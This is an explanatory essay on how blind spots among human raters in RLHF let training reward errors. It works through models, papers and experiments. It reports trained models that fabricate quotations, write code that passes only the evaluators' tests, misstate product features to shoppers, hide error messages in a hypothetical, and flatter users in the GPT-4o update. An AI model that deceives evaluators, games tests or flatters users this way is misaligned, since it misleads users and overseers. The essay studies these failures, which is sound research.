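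Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) hired three experts in each of seven fields to mark errors in answers to everyday questions and say which answer they preferred. The experts' agreement on the preferred answer ranged from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law, with an average of 0.36. Experts had to have a degree in the subject or be studying for one, which doesn't guarantee that they knew each question's topic. The researchers measured agreement on only about 15% of the questions, roughly 14 per field, so the ranking of fields may be mostly chance.

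An expert can also be persuaded by a weak answer. One expert in Xu and colleagues' study compared two explanations of why men go bald on top but not at the sides, and preferred the one that gave both hormonal and environmental causes because the other offered only one theory. But the environmental cause was extra sun on the top of the head, which is at best a minor factor in this kind of baldness. The expert did notice that both answers left out genetics.

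The most direct way to test experts is to plant errors and count how many they find. In 2008, Schroter and colleagues did this with peer reviewers for the medical journal BMJ, inserting nine major and five minor errors into each of three reports of medical trials. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that the study asked 607 reviewers and that the average number of major errors found was 2.6. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages from 2.58 to 3.0 for the three reports. The reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

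Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, since one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper. Several reviewers together would also do better than one. If each had a 29% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, three reviewers would together find about 64% of the errors, or nearly six of the nine. They would find fewer if some of the errors were ones that reviewers rarely look for.

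Knowing medicine is also different from knowing how to check a trial. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* mentions a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers using an online checklist detected inadequate reporting more accurately than journals' usual process did. Training alone seems to help less. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools four trials with 616 reviewers and finds no effect of training on the quality of their reports, though the estimate is imprecise.

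### Disagreement about facts and about standards

Experts who disagree about an answer, like the mathematicians who split over some of the proofs, may differ over facts, such as whether blood thinners dissolve clots. They may also differ over standards, since whether a short or a thorough explanation serves a beginner better depends on what the rater values.

The experts who rated the news summaries agreed much more after seeing each other's scores, so some of them may have missed things at first. But people also move towards their colleagues' opinions to avoid standing out, so the increase in agreement may be partly conformity. Asking the experts for reasons as well as scores would help to show whether they had noticed missed errors or conformed.

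Sachdeva and colleagues' results suggest that a good deal of the disagreement among experts comes from differing standards. Physics has more settled answers than law, so if experts disagreed mainly about facts, physicists should agree more than lawyers. Instead the lawyers agreed more, though with so few questions this is only a hint. The physicists were choosing between two popular explanations, so they could have agreed on the facts but disagreed about which explanation was better.

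In Hwang and colleagues' small group of annotators, one person's rankings mostly followed how relevant and complete the reports were, while another's depended much more on whether the claims had enough support. Experts in Xu and colleagues' study also often disagreed because they gave different weight to the same qualities.

Experts can't always write their standards down. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), Lin, Hirota and colleagues studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as originality and market size. The researchers adjusted a language model to predict each expert's scores, first using only the expert's background and then adding the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts and better for only one. The experts may have relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words. They also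 described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some descriptions may have been rationalisations.

An expert's label can serve as ground truth when the question has an answer that doesn't depend on who is asked, and the expert knows that specific subject and has the necessary sources and time. It helps if the expert doesn't know who wrote the answer and a second expert independently reaches the same verdict. Checking whether a cited trial included children can meet these conditions, but judging which report is better usually can't.

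Experts can also agree more when the question is narrower. Professional translators who mark individual errors agree more than raters who give each passage a single score, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023). The translators' agreement was still only 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English.

An error marked by an expert is much stronger evidence than the absence of marks, because someone else can check the marked error. If a reviewer typically finds three of nine major errors, a clean report is weak evidence that there are none. A study that treats everything the experts left unmarked as correct will overstate the experts' accuracy and count a non-expert who finds an additional error as mistaken. Planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know where they are, but such errors may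 be easier or harder to find than the ones a model makes.

When experts apply different standards, a majority vote hides the difference. A more accurate record includes each expert's rating and what that expert was looking for.

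## What does a model learn from raters who cannot see an error?

A reward model learns what to score highly from its raters' choices. When raters miss an error, the error's effect on training depends on how they choose between the answers. They might choose at random, or they might consistently pick the flawed answer because it reads better.

Suppose a model writes two answers that give the formula for a pendulum's period. The complete answer includes the condition "for small swings", and the clipped answer is identical except that it leaves those words out. The clipped answer's claim is false for wide swings, but nothing in the answer shows this.

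### Random mistakes, blind spots and reversed preferences

Raters who all know that the condition matters but are sometimes careless might each pick the complete answer 70% of the time, so a single label would be wrong 30% of the time. A majority vote of 11 such raters would be wrong about 8% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Random mistakes average out, which helps explain how InstructGPT could improve even though its raters often disagreed.

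Other raters might not notice the condition at all. If the two answers look equally good to them, they pick each half the time, and collecting more labels only brings the measured share closer to 50%. The reward model then gives both answers the same score. A quality that a whole group of raters systematically misses is called a blind spot.

Raters might also notice the extra words in the complete answer and take them for clutter. Suppose they pick that answer only 40% of the time. A majority of 11 such raters picks it about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. Adding raters therefore makes the wrong majority verdict more likely, and the reward model learns to score answers with the flaw above answers without it.

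Agreement between raters doesn't show whether they favor the complete answer or the incomplete one. Two raters who choose independently will agree 58% of the time whether each picks the complete answer 70% of the time or 30% of the time.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also treats these problems separately. It classifies raters' mistakes and disagreements as label noise, and their preference for fluent wrong answers as "confidence bias". It recommends addressing confidence bias with fact-checking, expert labels and retrieved sources, and doesn't suggest collecting more of the same labels.

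Some evidence suggests that raters' errors lean in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistency was systematic in two datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If these raters had shared everyone else's opinions and only made random mistakes, the averages should have moved much less. But judgments of harm involve values as well as facts, so the figures don't show how often raters miss the same factual errors.

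### How a small majority becomes a habit

Most groups of raters are mixed. Suppose that experts pick the complete answer 90% of the time and non-experts 40%, and that experts supply a share s of the labels. The complete answer then wins with probability

0.9s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.5s

which reaches 50% when s is 0.2. If experts supply less than a fifth of the labels, the reward model scores the clipped answer higher.

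Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. With no experts, raters prefer the clipped answer by 60 to 40, so its score is higher by log(1.5), or about 0.41. Training can turn this small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the policy that best balances the score against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With two answers the reasoning is short. At the optimum, score minus penalty must be the same for both answers, since otherwise the policy could earn more by giving one of them more often. Rearranging that equality gives

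π(clipped) / π(complete) = π₀(clipped) / π₀(complete) × exp( (r(clipped) − r(complete)) / β )

The new odds are the starting odds multiplied by a factor that grows very fast with the difference in scores. Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1. Dividing the score difference of 0.41 by 0.1 gives an exponent of about 4.1 and a factor of about 58. The trained model then gives 58 clipped answers for every complete one, so about 98% of its answers are clipped. *RLVF* (2024), a paper on training models from verbal feedback, writes the same kind of result as a ratio raised to the power 1/β. Here the factor of 58 is 1.5 to the power of 10.

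| Share of labels from experts | Labels favouring the complete answer | Clipped answers after training (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 98% |
| 10% | 45% | 88% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 55% | 12% |
| 50% | 65% | 0.2% |

From the second row to the fourth, the share of labels favouring the complete answer rises from 45% to 55%. Someone inspecting the dataset could easily miss that change, but the trained model goes from usually omitting the condition to usually including it.

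These numbers are only illustrative. If non-experts picked the complete answer 45% of the time, experts would need to supply only slightly more than a ninth of the labels for most labels to favor it. If non-experts picked it 30% of the time, experts would need to supply slightly more than a third. If non-experts picked it more than half the time, the problem would disappear.

The calculation also assumes that every label counts equally, that the reward model reproduces the raters' overall split exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. Real answers differ in many ways at once, so differences in length or tone can outweigh a lead of 0.41 on one point. The effect of a β of 0.1 also depends on the scale of the scores.

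With a β of 1, the trained model would clip 60% of its answers, the same share that the raters preferred. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) shows that the model matches the raters' split only if β is 1 and the model was equally likely to give either answer before training. With no penalty (β = 0), the model would give the majority's answer every time, even if the raters split 51 to 49.

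Xiao and colleagues want models to reflect minority opinions, so they propose a different penalty that makes the model produce each answer as often as raters prefer it. This makes sense for matters of taste. When raters overlook a missing condition, it would only reduce the harm, because 60% of the answers would still omit the condition. It would also make the model less accurate when raters are careless but knowledgeable. If they prefer the complete answer by 70 to 30, standard training at a β of 0.1 produces it more than 99.9% of the time, and matching the raters' split would lower that to 70%.

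### What the starting model contributes

Training can make a habit more common only if the starting model already shows it at least occasionally, but a low starting rate may be enough. In the example, if the starting model clips 5% of its answers and the raters prefer clipped answers 60 to 40, the trained model clips about 75%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this for any behaviour, though their main interest is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Training makes a behaviour more common if, among the starting model's answers, the average of exp(r/β) is higher for those that show the behaviour than for those that don't. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The effect vanishes if the starting model almost never or almost always behaves that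 way.

The exponential gives the highest scores so much weight that training can make a type of answer more common even if its average score is lower. Suppose every complete answer scores 0, while 95% of clipped answers score −0.2 and the other 5%, which are especially smooth, score 1. Clipped answers then average −0.14. With a β of 1, training reduces their share from 50% to 48%. With a β of 0.1, which means stronger training, the smooth answers gain so much weight that the trained model clips more than 99.9% of its answers. A developer who tested the model after light training would see an improvement, but stronger training on the same reward model would reverse it. This is over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the proxy reward after quality has stopped rising with it.

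Choosing the highest-scoring of a model's drafts, as WebGPT did with 64 drafts per question, has a similar effect. Suppose a model clips 10% of its drafts, and clipped drafts always score higher than complete ones. At least one of 64 drafts will be clipped 99.9% of the time, and the filter will then choose a clipped one, however small the difference in score. Real drafts also differ in other ways, and those differences would usually decide which one is chosen.

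### Why a quality that nobody rewards still suffers

Raters' blind spots can make a model worse because it writes answers of limited length, so words used for one quality aren't available for another. The example with two answers doesn't show this effect, because the model only chooses between fixed answers. If raters are indifferent to the condition, both answers get the same score, and the trained model clips as often as before.

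Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, analyse this with a model from economics. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people who work under incentives shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns to each. Its behaviour depends partly on what people really want and partly on what the evaluation rewards, and a number λ between 0 and 1 gives the weight of the evaluation. If a quality's true importance is w and its reward is r, the system treats its importance as

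- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers the quality,
- (1 − λ)w if it doesn't.

Suppose a model has 100 words to divide between explaining the pendulum formula and stating its limits. Both matter equally, and the value of each grows with the square root of the words given to it, so the best division is 50 words each. Now suppose that raters reward the explanation at its true value but miss a fraction λ of the value of the limits. A model that maximizes their ratings gives 80 words to the explanation and 20 to the limits if λ is 0.5, and 99 and 1 if λ is 0.9. The limits lose space even though no rater dislikes them, because the same words earn more reward when used for explanation.

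Wang and Huang prove that qualities the evaluation doesn't cover never get more effort than is ideal, and that the total value always falls short of the best possible. They conclude that the distortion is structural and that no patch will remove it. But the theorem doesn't show that the loss is large. In the example, the answer loses 5% of its value when λ is 0.5 and 23% when λ is 0.9.

The theorem also assumes that effort on one quality does not improve the others. In practice, a model that raters reward for accuracy on subjects they know might also state more limits in its answers on every subject, which would improve a quality that raters do not reward.

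Agents that use tools may be harder to evaluate fully. Wang and Huang assume that each tool, and a fixed share of tool pairs, adds a quality that needs its own check, such as whether the output of a search suits the program that uses it. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Unless the evaluation budget grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero as tools are added. It is an open question how many real pairs need a separate check.

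### How bad can it get?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that pursues an incomplete goal as far as it can. A person cares about several attributes of the world but gives the machine a goal that mentions only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so the machine can't keep raising one without eventually lowering another.

If the machine settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

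Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. If no amount can be negative, the best state has 5 of each, which total 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, which total about 14. In their simulation, total value first rose and then fell, so stopping early would have been better.

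They also prove the stronger result that the machine will eventually push the person below any given level of well-being, however low, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete goal if and only if moving the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person. Diminishing returns are a typical reason it would be bad, because more revenue eventually stops making up for a collapsing community.

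A language model only partly meets these conditions. The penalty for drifting stops the policy long before it has removed everything that goes unrewarded. The number of boundary conditions in an answer also can't fall below zero, which limits how much of the missing quality can be lost. The first result is therefore more relevant here than the second. The worst case can still be bad, such as flu advice with no warning about the paracetamol in the hot drink.

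Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep gaining by revising the machine's goal often enough, provided the machine changes the world slowly and lowers one attribute only in order to raise another. Each revised goal has to include whatever the person now cares about most. Somebody therefore has to notice which attribute has been falling, and raters who cannot see that attribute will not notice its decline.

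### Raters who see only part of what happened

The models so far assume that raters have a blind spot. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives it from what raters can observe. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant installs software while the rater sees only a log of messages. The assistant can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean that an installation failed and the assistant hid the error, or that the assistant never attempted it. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the log with the higher expected value.

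Suppose a rater values a failure with a visible error at −5, a hidden failure at −7 because it is harder to fix, and no attempt at 0. If the rater thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt, its expected value is −3.5. The rater therefore prefers the empty log to the visible error, and the reward model learns to favour suppressing errors, even though a hidden failure is actually worth −7. The rater would prefer the log with the error only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/7, or about 71%.

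Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a system earns a higher score by making raters overestimate its work. The term doesn't imply intent to deceive.

Suspicious raters cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and the rater suspects that nothing was installed. The assistant can settle the doubt by turning on a long, detailed log, though the rater would prefer not to read it. Lang and colleagues use the term "overjustification" for a system giving up real value to avoid being underestimated. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

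"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the behaviour that looks best to the rater differs from the behaviour that is best, a system trained to the optimum will show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited, that the same events always look the same to the rater, and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula given their beliefs. The last assumption is optimistic, because real raters are less consistent.

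A non-expert can see every word of the clipped pendulum answer, but if they assume that a formula without conditions needs none, the missing condition affects them the same way the empty log does. A suspicious reader might instead want a reference for every sentence, and a model trained on that reader's choices would fill its answers with references. The votes in Search Arena fit this pattern, because irrelevant citations were correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones were.

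Raters would do better if they knew the model's tendencies. Lang and colleagues note that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the model behaves would give accurate feedback on average, even without seeing the results. No real rater knows a new model that well, but one who has learned that models often leave out conditions could at least give less credit to sentences that state no conditions.

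### When can labels reveal the true objective?

A developer who knew what raters believed about each log could interpret their labels in light of those beliefs. A vote for an empty log would count as approval of what the rater thought had happened, even if something else had. Lang and colleagues prove that with this knowledge and unlimited comparisons, a developer can recover the true objective, except for any differences that cancel out when averaged over what the raters think might have happened.

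These exceptions can be dangerous. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors along the way. If the rater thinks both equally likely, their labels determine only the average value of the two. Assigning 10 to both leads to the same labels as assigning 100 to suppressing errors and −80 to leaving them visible. These objectives can't be told apart with any number of labels, and an assistant trained on the second would suppress errors whenever it could. But in the example with the detailed log, the values don't cancel out this way, so the objective can be determined from enough labels.

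Lang and colleagues tested training that accounts for raters' beliefs in four small simulations where they knew those beliefs exactly. It led to the best behaviour in three of them, while standard training did so in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the labels in that case still fitted more than one objective. They also prove that small errors in describing the raters' beliefs cause only small harm, as long as no such ambiguity remains.

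Nobody can list a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing those beliefs in terms of the qualities the rater perceives in an answer. This approach also covers raters who can see everything but don't understand all of it.

In one example, a rater judges code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether it does its job. Only one piece of code contains a security flaw, and the rater misses it. The rater's scores therefore contain no information about how much security flaws matter. An objective that rewards security flaws fits the scores as well as the true objective does.

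Adding a single piece of code whose flaw the rater notices solves the problem if the developer knows which flaw that was. Suppose that working code is worth 4 points and a flaw subtracts 10. The rater gives 4 to the code with the unnoticed flaw and −6 to the code with the noticed one. A developer who knows which flaw the rater noticed can work out that the penalty is 10. A developer who assumes that the rater noticed both will choose the single penalty that best fits both scores, which is 5, half the true figure.

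In general, raters must notice each quality in at least some answers, and in enough different combinations to separate its value from that of the others. More labels don't help if no rater ever notices a quality. Even when some raters do, the developer still has to know what each one noticed. Lang and Forré suggest that a language model could estimate this but haven't tested the idea. Their main analysis also assumes that raters give exact scores, which contain more information than a choice between two answers.

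*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about raters who are biased on only some prompts. A limited number of labels may not be enough to tell which of several possible objectives is the true one, but marking the affected prompts is enough to recover which answer is better. The labels don't show which prompts are affected, so someone has to know where the raters go wrong.

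Raters' assumptions about the system's abilities also matter. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rater who prefers a short route along a cliff because they expect the car to drive perfectly. Even though the rater saw the whole route, the label is harmful because a less capable car trained on it may go over the edge.

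### Raters who know different things

A large group of raters includes experts on almost every subject, but standard training doesn't record who they are. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) describes this as a problem of choosing whom to ask. In the paper's model, each rater's reliability depends on the question. The same rater can almost always pick the better option on one kind of question and do little better than chance on another.

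Experiments tested the idea with four simulated teachers on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk. The walker's average final reward was 259 when the program chose teachers at random and 890 when it always asked the most expert teacher. For the pole, the averages were 396 and 756, but the results varied so much over only five runs that chance could explain the difference.

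The program needed each teacher's reliability in advance, which developers rarely have for human raters. Some comparisons also fell outside every teacher's expertise, so choosing the best teacher couldn't help with those.

The model is also optimistic in assuming that teachers never prefer the worse option on average. Even if they are close to guessing, enough labels would eventually correct their mistakes. The non-experts in the pendulum example do prefer the worse answer, so their reliability would have to be negative to fit the model. The experiment therefore shows the harm that unevenly distributed noise can do, and a reversed preference could do more.

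In the pendulum example, the result also depends on who rates which questions. Suppose specialists supply 30% of the labels but are spread evenly over 15 fields, and the developer assigns questions at random. Physicists then supply only 2% of the labels on a physics question, and the trained model clips about 97% of its answers. If the same specialists saw only questions from their own fields, experts would supply 30% of the labels on every question, and the model would clip about 12%. In both cases, the developer could truthfully report that specialists supplied 30% of the labels.

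### Can a reward model judge better than its raters?

A reward model may be able to recognise errors that its raters miss, because it usually starts as a language model trained on more physics than most raters will ever read. It might learn a general rule from cases that raters judge well and apply it to cases they can't judge. For example, most people would object to the answer "The shop opens at nine" if they know that it's closed on Sundays. From many such labels, a reward model could learn to prefer answers that state the conditions their claims depend on, and so favour the complete answer about pendulums.

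Lang and Forré mention this idea, known as easy-to-hard generalisation, as a reason to show raters only behaviour that they can evaluate correctly. Language models seem to have some of the necessary knowledge. In Zyskind's experiment, for instance, systems rejected most of their own overstatements when asked directly. But a reward model also has to use this knowledge when it scores an answer, and it is trained only to predict what raters will choose.

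However, a different rule, rewarding a condition if a typical rater would notice its absence, fits the familiar cases equally well. Both rules favour the same answer about the shop's opening hours, but they favour different answers about the pendulum. If the training data include pendulum pairs labelled by non-experts, training favours the second rule because it predicts those labels better.

This means that a more precise reward model can be worse. Suppose that non-experts pick the complete answer 80% of the time on familiar subjects and 40% on unfamiliar ones, and that 30% of the pairs are about familiar subjects. A crude reward model that gives conditions the same weight everywhere learns from the overall share, which is

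0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%

and so it slightly favours complete answers on every subject. A reward model that can tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones fits the labels better and learns to favour clipped answers about pendulums. Adding more labels on unfamiliar subjects would spoil the crude model too, since it needs at least a quarter of the pairs to be familiar.

Leaving out the unfamiliar pairs would remove the labels that favour the wrong rule. Both rules would then fit the remaining data equally well, and the reward model would learn whichever its earlier training had made easier to learn. Lang and colleagues similarly argue that when several objectives fit the feedback equally well, no learning method can reliably find the right one without a built-in bias towards it. To find out which rule a reward model has learned, a developer would have to test it on pairs where an expert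 knows the answer.

Somebody also has to decide which pairs to leave out, and a rater who doesn't know that the pendulum formula holds only within a limited range has no reason to skip the pendulum pair.

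## Has this been seen in trained models?

If raters miss some errors, training on their choices should make a model better at pleasing them without making it more accurate. To test this, researchers need tasks with known answers, so they can compare what raters approve with what is correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two such tasks. In the first, the model read a passage averaging 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, the model wrote programs. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

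For the questions, the team trained with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so it built a stand-in. Because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by running two or three simple tests, the stand-in rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The stand-in agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

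People then judged the answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The team hired 35 readers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

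| Set-up | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | False positive rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

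Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. In the first, the readers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. The readers still used their full three minutes, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators individually made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. But there were only ten students, and the increase in mistakes on programs was barely significant (p = 0.049).

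As a control, Wen and colleagues trained other models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy improved and the false positive rate rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the larger rise in the first models. On the question-answering task, though, the control makes rewarding correctness look slightly better than it is. Those models were not rewarded for their arguments, which were so unconvincing that readers often answered "unsure", and the team counted that as not approving.

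### How the wrong answers became convincing

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but what it invented before training was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. One question asked about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money, and defended it with made-up quotations full of statistics. A reader agreed, giving the statistics as a reason. The statistics described gains to national economies, so they wouldn't have supported the answer even if they had been real.

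The trained model also quoted real sentences selectively, which can fool even a reader who checks that the quotations exist. Its arguments became more consistent too. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot.

After training, the model's incorrect programs could similarly pass all three to five tests that a student wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. Yet it passed all of the student's tests, while the earlier model's program failed the first one. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, so students relied more on tests. It made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

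Training had removed many of the contradictions and crashes that evaluators could see but left the errors they couldn't. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because training rewarded whatever got past the checks. The behaviour may also be hard to detect from the model's internal activity. A method that looks there for signs of wrongdoing worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on this one.

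### What the models never saw

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll repeated the training because they wanted to build on the experiment. Their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen's team had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

They found a likely reason in the code. During training, the program cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it classified most of the questions as unanswerable from the cut versions. The reward models were given none of the story, only the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument.

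So the policy usually had to guess, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. Training could improve little except how persuasive the argument sounded. The paper mentioned neither restriction. It presented its set-up as standard practice, in contrast to earlier experiments in which researchers had deliberately built in the misbehaviour.

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll reran the version with the general reward model, this time giving the full stories to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to a model that could take in longer texts and had it reason before answering. The proxy reward and true accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. (A training curve in the same write-up starts lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%.)

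The critics then hid the text again but kept the new model and the reasoning step. Accuracy dropped a lot, but it didn't keep falling as the reward rose, as it had when they repeated the original training. The missing text clearly did great harm, but the older model or the lack of reasoning must have contributed too, so the critics' result doesn't support their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible. They didn't test the other two changes separately, partly because each run took eight expensive processors about three days.

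The researchers also tested only accuracy in the rerun. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how people would judge the repaired model's remaining wrong answers. A model can become more accurate overall and still be more convincing when it is wrong.

The programming result has weaker versions of the same problem. The training code cut off the descriptions of roughly 30% of the programming tasks, so the model may have lacked information it needed. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun the experiment. The experiment also doesn't directly show what a model learns from preference labels, because its reward came from tests that the researchers chose.

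Wen's team replied that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones. They had withheld the passage from the reward model trained on verdicts because they wanted to imitate real supervision, where people short of time can't check every answer against a long source.

This describes many raters fairly, but the human verdicts used to train this reward model came from judges who had no time limit and had other help checking the arguments. Nothing in the reply justifies hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer the question, either. Real systems do sometimes write without reading their sources. For example, some research agents cite pages they haven't opened. But a developer who noticed this in training would normally fix it.

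The critics don't dispute that people accepted more wrong answers from these trained models. The experiment is good evidence that training can teach a model to persuade when neither the model nor its grader has the information to tell which answers are right, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training. The critics accept that the incentive to mislead is real, though they think the reported effects are probably much too large.

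The study also provides little evidence about expertise, because it didn't compare experts with novices. Wen and colleagues instead limited the evaluators' time and, as it turned out, the reward models' access to the source. Answering a question about a story requires time to read it but no special knowledge. The students knew Python but still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs, so working knowledge wasn't enough to catch errors reliably in ten minutes with a few simple tests.

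### Raters who learn how things turned out

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner experiment on access. A chatbot advised a shopper choosing among three products. The chatbot could see a table of all the products' features, while the shopper had to ask about most of them. In training, a language model played the shopper, made a decision in each of two conversations, and said which conversation it preferred. Depending on the condition, it gave this preference either straight away or after learning whether the product it had bought met its requirements.

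The researchers trained the same starting model on each set of labels, then had 200 people shop with one or the other.

| | Trained on immediate labels | Trained on labels given after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

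A purchase that didn't meet the shopper's requirements scored −1 for benefit, and buying nothing scored 0. The two models look equally good if you read only the first row. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper needed a screen with 8K resolution. A model trained on immediate labels said two of the three products had it, but none did.

The labels came from a simulated shopper who couldn't check anything, and few real raters are that limited. The shopper's knowledge of televisions was the same in both conditions, so differences in expertise can't explain the result.

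The same team examined its trained models more closely in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. When its table showed that a product lacked the desired feature, one model described the product as having it in 11.8% of cases before training on immediate labels and 67.9% after. When the table gave no information, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

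Liang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure the probability the model assigned to each claim, and found that its claims matched these probabilities less closely than before. The model still had much of the information, but its claims no longer reflected it, so confusion alone doesn't explain the change.

Training also increased paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. This is close to dropping a boundary condition. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 on the benefit scale before training and 0.89 after, which made it more harmful than claims without evidence. However, a language model did the counting, and people agree poorly on what counts as paltering or empty rhetoric. The increases in misleading language were also much smaller, between about 4% and 10%,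 in tests unrelated to the shop.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the clicks had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

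OpenAI released the new version after its automated evaluations looked good and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, had said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

OpenAI weighed these testers' impressions against the good results from users and chose to launch. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

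None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style, so this was not simply a case of managers ignoring an error that experts had caught. The testers were model designers who knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, not subject experts like a pharmacist who knows flu medicine. A feeling that something is off is useful only if testers don't have it about most updates, and OpenAI gives no figures on how often they do.

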